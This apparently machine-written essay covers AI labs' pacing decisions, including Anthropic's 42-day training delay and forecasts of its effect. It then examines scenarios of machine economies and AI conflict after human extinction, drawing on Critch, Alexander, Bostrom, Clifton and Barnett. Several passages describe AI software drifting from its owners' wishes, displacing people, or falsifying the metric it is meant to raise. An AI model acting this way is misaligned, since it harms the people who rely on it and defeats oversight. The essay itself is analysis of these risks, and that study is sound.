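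Readers of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic's delay was real. One suggested that the company might have finished pretraining some models and already planned to spend the next weeks on later stages. Another answered that faking a pause would be a foolish risk, because an employee would probably expose it. Investors weren't alarmed. Parekh cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that hurts the company and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways outsiders can't easily see.

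### How much time the delay bought

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates the effect of Anthropic's 42-day delay. In the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or roughly 5–7% of its length, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic postponed one stage of the work and carried on with the rest of its research. Its staff could keep improving their methods in December and use them in January.

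Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same forecasting model to estimate when superintelligence would arrive under such rules.

| Wait before using a new model for research | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all office work | Superintelligence |
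|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days | – | – | 126 days later |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months later | About 3.5–5 months later | – |

These waits add up because they apply to each new model. They still add much less time than the extra year or two Amodei had hoped for in September, since researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The two sets of estimates also use the same model of AI progress, so their agreement doesn't show that it is right.

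The number of days isn't the only measure of success. Anthropic wanted time to secure its next model before training it, and six weeks may be enough for some of that work. Amodei and his colleagues had effective control over when their own training run began, but much less over how soon anyone would build a dangerous system.

### Why they didn't stop for longer

Even a company that stops completely can delay the field only by the length of its lead. If the leader is 30 days ahead and stops for 42, its rival overtakes it, and the field is delayed by only 30 days. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones.

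In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley explained why a company that fears disaster might still keep going. Suppose its leaders think a good outcome is 80% likely if they build the technology quickly, but only 60% likely if a rival does. Stopping alone would then lower the chance of a good outcome. But if each company trusts itself more than it trusts the others, all of them can reason this way, which puts them in the position of North and South in the earlier example.

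In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which said "intense competitive pressure" kept any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow everyone down. After Amodei called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed within a day, according to Parekh. OpenAI later proposed common rules and said its pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of companies deciding case by case.

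But rivalry is only part of the explanation, because the people in charge didn't all want to stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei calls a full pause undesirable as well as infeasible. He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, expects the technology to bring great benefits, and thinks it can be built safely. Lifland would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek a deal with China, since he thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years. Anthropic's delay therefore had a small effect partly because of what its leaders wanted and partly because of what they thought they could do alone.

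Carvalho's prediction held for the field as a whole but not for individual companies, which halted some of their work for days or weeks. At the time, they still depended on people who cared about safety. Amodei says that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies take much more interest in the practice. But an employer has to care what researchers think of it only while it needs to hire them, and the same companies are trying to automate their research.

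## If no humans remain

If companies automate their own research along with everything else, machines could eventually build, repair and improve one another without human help. They could then keep running after the last person died. Today's machines could not, because the mines, power stations and chip factories they depend on still need human staff.

People might disappear in several ways. Governments at war could build robots that hunt the other side's citizens and leaders until nobody is left on either side. An AI system could win a war against humanity. Machines could use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need, or, as Kulveit and colleagues suggest, markets could stop maintaining the supply chains that keep people alive because other customers pay better. People could also have too few children. The philosopher Nick Bostrom noted in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004)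 that couples in rich countries often have far fewer children than they could support.

### Would the economy go on?

In his 2016 post on Slate Star Codex, Alexander described a tiny economy that needs no people. One company buys steel and makes mining robots, and another buys mining robots and produces steel. The two could keep trading until they had filled the universe with steel and robots, even if nobody else wanted either. A set of automated firms that buy only from and sell only to one another is a closed economic loop.

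Such a loop has to produce more than it wears out. Suppose a robot contains two tonnes of steel and digs up enough ore in its working life to make three. A hundred robots then yield enough steel for 150 new ones, and those yield enough for 225. If the good ore runs out and the lifetime yield falls to 1.8 tonnes, a hundred robots leave only 90 successors, and the loop shrinks until it stops. A real loop would also have to replace its chips, roads and power stations. Alexander didn't know whether anything as complicated as a whole economy could form one by accident, but he pointed out that it would only have to happen once.

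He doubted that anyone would set up such a loop on purpose, because nobody has a reason to pay for one with no human customer. His example of an accidental loop is two bidding programs that pushed the price of a book on fly genetics above $20 million. This shows that programs can react to each other in ways nobody intended, but these two only had to change a price, while a loop that included mining would also have to dig up ore.

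However, a loop can start with human customers and lose them later. Suppose automated industry produces 100 a year, of which 95 goes into more machines and 5 goes to the owners' yachts and dinners. The owners have a good reason to reinvest so much, because the 5 grows along with everything else. If they all die, the yacht builders lose their customers, but the other 95 was already passing between machines. In today's American economy, which runs mostly on consumer spending, the same deaths would eliminate most demand. Alexander's objection therefore gets weaker the longer people reinvest nearly everything before they disappear.

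*When AIs become consumers* (Rushkoff, 2025) describes how machines could become customers while people are still alive. AI agents would earn cryptocurrency by working for companies, then spend it on energy, memory and processing power. Technology firms could sell to trillions of agents and do without most human buyers. A small elite would live in luxury, and everyone else would presumably die out. Rushkoff attributes this vision to technology billionaires and doubts that AI is close to making it possible.

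What automated programs did after their owners died would depend largely on the instructions the owners had left. A program that needed its owner's approval for every large purchase could no longer make one, and a program that had to please human customers could no longer do its job. But a program that had to raise its company's share price could carry on, because a share can have a price without a living shareholder. Alexander imagines a company that destroys South America for profit and kills many of its own shareholders, since its goal is to make their shares valuable, not to keep them alive. It might even accept the end of humanity if other automated companies took over as investors.

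The law might not stop it either. Foundations already spend money according to the wishes of founders who died long ago. In many countries an estate without heirs goes to the state, which software might be running by then.

When part of today's economy serves only itself, people call it a bubble, and it usually bursts when investors try to take their money out and spend it on something else. An economy without people would have no such investors, but it could still end in stranger ways. Alexander suggests that automated companies might take over the stock market, set every share price to infinity and never do anything again. If a program's only task is to make a number go up, falsifying the number may well be easier than producing steel.

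### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes a loop of trade between automated companies that forms while people are still alive. Companies buy software to help their managers and find that it can replace the managers. Firms that don't use it fall behind. Automated firms in materials, property, construction and utilities begin to trade mostly with one another, because they negotiate faster than people can. They join with factories that can make almost anything to form what Critch calls the production web, which needs nothing from companies outside it.

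At first, people do very well. Goods are cheap, and workers who lose their jobs get generous retirement packages. Even board members can't tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". By the time everybody agrees that something is wrong, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for their basic needs. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen then gradually run out.

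Critch tells the story several times with the steps in a different order. Software replaces the managers first in one version and the engineers first in another, and in a third, banks automate themselves to keep up with the companies. The ending stays the same because competition rewards whoever automates next. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, which keeps going even if one person wanders off or someone else takes the lead. If he is right, fixing or shutting down one company would not be enough to prevent that ending.

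The hardest part of Critch's story to believe is that the oxygen runs out. A company whose software did what its owners wanted could compete just as hard while spending a little of the proceeds on keeping them alive. Critch's companies don't do this because their true objectives are huge networks of numbers that nobody can read, tuned to whatever worked in business. Unless the owners have already died of something else, the story therefore needs either software that has drifted away from their wishes or boards that tell it to stop consulting them because their rivals' software doesn't wait for approval.

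The British philosopher Nick Land thinks capitalism has always worked like this. In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, he contrasts a thermostat, which corrects any change in temperature, with an economy in which trade and industry keep stimulating each other's growth. He concludes that this process just "grows in order to grow", and that mankind is its "temporary host, not its master". He has expected people to lose their place since at least 1994, when he wrote a line that d'Ancona quotes in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*: "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future". Alexander says that Land inspired his post, though he may have misread Land.

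Land's description of runaway growth doesn't show that growth can continue without people. So far, growth has always depended on human workers and buyers, and it can run out of materials, as the steel loop does. Land also says that anything able to keep speeding up social change must be capital. That makes his theory very hard to test, because whatever keeps speeding up social change counts as confirmation.

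Trammell's point that whoever saves more ends up owning most of the wealth supports part of Land's conclusion. Suppose two automated estates are equally rich when the last person dies, and each earns 10% a year. One reinvests everything, while the other, like the charity in Alexander's post, spends a tenth of its earnings on mathematics research and so grows by 9% a year. After a century, the first is (1.10 ÷ 1.09)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.5 times as large as the second and holds about 71% of their combined wealth. The share of wealth devoted only to growth therefore rises, even if nobody ever chose growth as a goal.

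The charity might last indefinitely with a shrinking share of the wealth. It might also disappear because the other estate had acquired the resources the charity needed, as Bostrom warns can happen to such competitors. The charity would be safer if the machines respected each other's property, but they might not if they could gain more by fighting.

### Would AI systems fight one another?

In the fastest version of Critch's story, automated organisations build factories that build more factories. Each takes about six hours to assemble and then produces five more a day until it uses up its resources. If none ran out, one factory would become 6⁷, or about 280,000, within a week, and a rival that started a day later would have a sixth as many. Three organisations avoid a war by dividing the Earth and the space above it into three cone-shaped sectors, the kind of peaceful deal that should exist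 under Fearon's bargaining model. But each then fortifies its own sector because it doesn't trust the others to keep the deal.

More advanced AI systems might be able to overcome the secrecy and mistrust that Fearon blamed for war. Clifton considers how in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, part of a series written with Martin and DiGiovanni. An AI system could copy itself and let a rival inspect the copy. If it had a weakness it needed to hide, copies of both systems could examine each other and send back only the information needed for a deal. The two systems could also build a successor whose goal was to carry out their treaty. People can't offer an AI this kind of proof.

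Clifton gives several reasons why AI systems might fight anyway. Designing a system that others can inspect may take time, and anyone who stopped to do it could fall behind. AI systems may also become able to start wars before they can redesign themselves or understand a rival's inner workings, in which case they might be little better than people at keeping the peace. Even very advanced civilisations might struggle to prove how willing they were to fight if others could find out only by running resource-intensive simulations of them.

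The pressure to hurry would be greatest in the early years of advanced AI, so the way humanity ended could affect what the machines did next. They would have plenty of time to arrange treaties if the population dwindled over several centuries, but if everyone died during an arms race, they might continue it.

Reliable promises can also cause war. Suppose two AI systems claim an ore field worth 100. Before either knows the other's choice, each binds itself to demand 60 or 40, and to fight if the demands add up to more than 100. If both demand 40, they split the remainder and get 50 each. If one demands 60 and the other 40, each gets what it demanded. If both demand 60, they fight and end up with 20 each.

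Let *q* be the chance that the other system demands 40. On average, demanding 60 is worth 60*q* + 20(1 − *q*), and demanding 40 is worth 50*q* + 40(1 − *q*). The larger demand is better whenever *q* is above two-thirds. If each system thinks the other is 80% likely to demand 40, both will demand 60. Neither can take back its promise, so they will have to fight, although both would have preferred any other result.

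Clifton calls these incompatible commitments and suggests ways to limit the damage. Systems could promise in advance to follow a second bargaining procedure if their first demands clash. Developers could also build an AI that treats a threat to do something harmless, such as simulating clouds, exactly as it would treat a threat against what its makers value. A rival could then threaten to simulate clouds, and carrying out the threat would do little harm. But both sides would need to make these arrangements before the dispute. Clifton also warns that making systems only partly more credible could make matters worse, because it might encourage them to make more threats.

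In theory, advanced AI systems could avoid war with each other more often than governments can, though not always. Nobody has yet seen two such systems bargain over something they were prepared to fight for.

### Quarrels that people leave behind

In 1974 the Japanese lieutenant Hiroo Onoda was still fighting the Second World War in the Philippines. He surrendered only after his former commander flew there and cancelled his orders. An army of machines might likewise keep defending the border of a country with no inhabitants, and no commander would be left to cancel its orders.

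Critch imagines two countries that set their systems to answer any attack by annihilating the enemy. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. The same happens if human officers make the final decision but have public orders to retaliate and are misinformed by the system. Whether surviving machines went on fighting would depend on the wording of their orders. Machines ordered to hold a piece of land could keep fighting over it, while those ordered to kill the enemy's people would have no targets left.

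Training could create rivalry between AI systems even if no human ordered it. Suppose developers make AI systems compete and keep whichever does best relative to its opponent. A system that loses 3 points to make its opponent lose 5 gains 2 points relative to that opponent, even though both are worse off. Clifton notes that similar pressures may have led spite to evolve. AI systems could also learn from human behaviour to be more aggressive than people would want on reflection. Clifton thinks AI systems are quite unlikely to care only about harming their opponents. But milder spite would make peaceful deals harder to find, as country A's wish for revenge did in the bargaining example.

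An ideology could also outlast its human believers if AI systems had adopted it. These systems might have little reason to continue some human disputes, such as which nation's families should live in a city. They could still disagree about how to arrange the universe, and any that believed they had to spread their ideology everywhere would come into conflict with anyone who had other plans for the same planets.

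Rank seems less likely to survive as a motive. Bostrom explains much showy behaviour as a way to advertise qualities that others can't easily see, as a peacock's tail advertises good genes. Many such displays attract mates, which machines that copy themselves don't need. Machines could also pay an auditor to confirm what they own or can do, as lenders today rely more on bank statements than on a customer's Rolex. They might still compete for rank if training had made them want it, or if a reputation for strength discouraged attacks.

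### What would be lost?

If mining robots feel nothing, a war between them doesn't harm them and prosperity doesn't benefit them. Bostrom imagines how a whole civilisation could come to feel nothing. People copy their minds into computers and, to save effort, start hiring specialised programs to do their arithmetic, then to talk for them, and then to make their decisions. Those who prefer to do these things themselves are less efficient and lose out. The result could be an intricate and very productive society in which nobody is conscious.

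In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called this an uninhabited society and compared it to a "Disneyland with no children". Slate Star Codex's *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014) quotes the passage.

Bostrom doesn't object in principle to machines replacing biological humans. He thinks it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon, as long as somebody is there to benefit. In another of his scenarios, the workers are conscious, but competition has eliminated friendship, art and play because they don't raise output. He uses both scenarios to argue that evolution could go on producing more complex and intelligent things while everything people value disappears, though he doesn't predict either outcome.

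Matthew Barnett, who co-wrote *Life after work*, is more hopeful about AI successors in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024). He suspects that consciousness arises naturally in sufficiently complex minds. Many people believe that humans and octopuses are both conscious, although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If both are conscious, consciousness probably evolved more than once. Barnett adds that most theories explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, and that machines could process information in the same way.

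Octopuses are weaker evidence about machines than about animals. Like people, they have nerve cells and bodies they must keep alive, while an AI system might do the same work in a very different way. If consciousness is unnecessary for that work, competition could remove it, as Bostrom fears. Barnett replies that AI systems trained to act in the physical world would face many of the pressures that animals faced. No agreed test for machine consciousness exists, so neither can settle the matter yet.

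They also need a view on which aims are worth having. Barnett imagines a civilisation that takes conscious pleasure in making paperclips, and doesn't think a person's desire for a luxury watch is much worthier. He quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who is less optimistic. Christiano says people tend to compare AI systems to children who will grow up and make strange art, when they could just as well imagine an "automated PepsiCo" spreading through the universe to maximise profit. Barnett answers that AI systems trained mostly on human data will probably absorb many human ideas about what is valuable. That seems more likely for AI systems developed from chatbots than for a mining-robot company whose software learned only from data about prices and ore.

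A universe full of conscious machines could be worse than one with no conscious beings. Pain probably evolved because it helps to guide behaviour. If pain were also the cheapest way to control robots, an economy that gave no weight to their welfare might create enormous suffering.

Alexander saw what he called a very faint glimmer of hope even for an economy with no conscious members. If countless tiny agents always did the most productive thing, their behaviour might become as regular as the laws of physics. Patterns could then appear among the agents, copy themselves and evolve, as life did from chemistry, and perhaps become intelligent. These beings might never discover that their world was an economy. He admitted that the idea was closer to science fiction than to a forecast.

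Even happy and admirable successors would not make up for every loss. Barnett thinks human extinction caused by AI would be bad mainly because everyone alive would die. He doesn't think it would be far worse than the deaths of billions from ageing over several decades, which will happen anyway unless medicine greatly extends life. On his view, a slow decline through low birth rates should be much less bad than a war, because it kills nobody. He rejects the wish to preserve humanity for its own sake as discrimination in favour of one species. But people can want humanity to continue without thinking that humans are superior, just as parents can love their own children most without thinking them better than other people's.

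Bentham's Bulldog points out that human values would change greatly over such long periods even if people stayed in charge. The same essay suggests a compromise in which present values govern the region of space around us, while distant regions are used to create as much value as possible. This might satisfy both people who care about humanity and people who care about value wherever it occurs. But people would have to reach this agreement while they still had the power to refuse a worse one.
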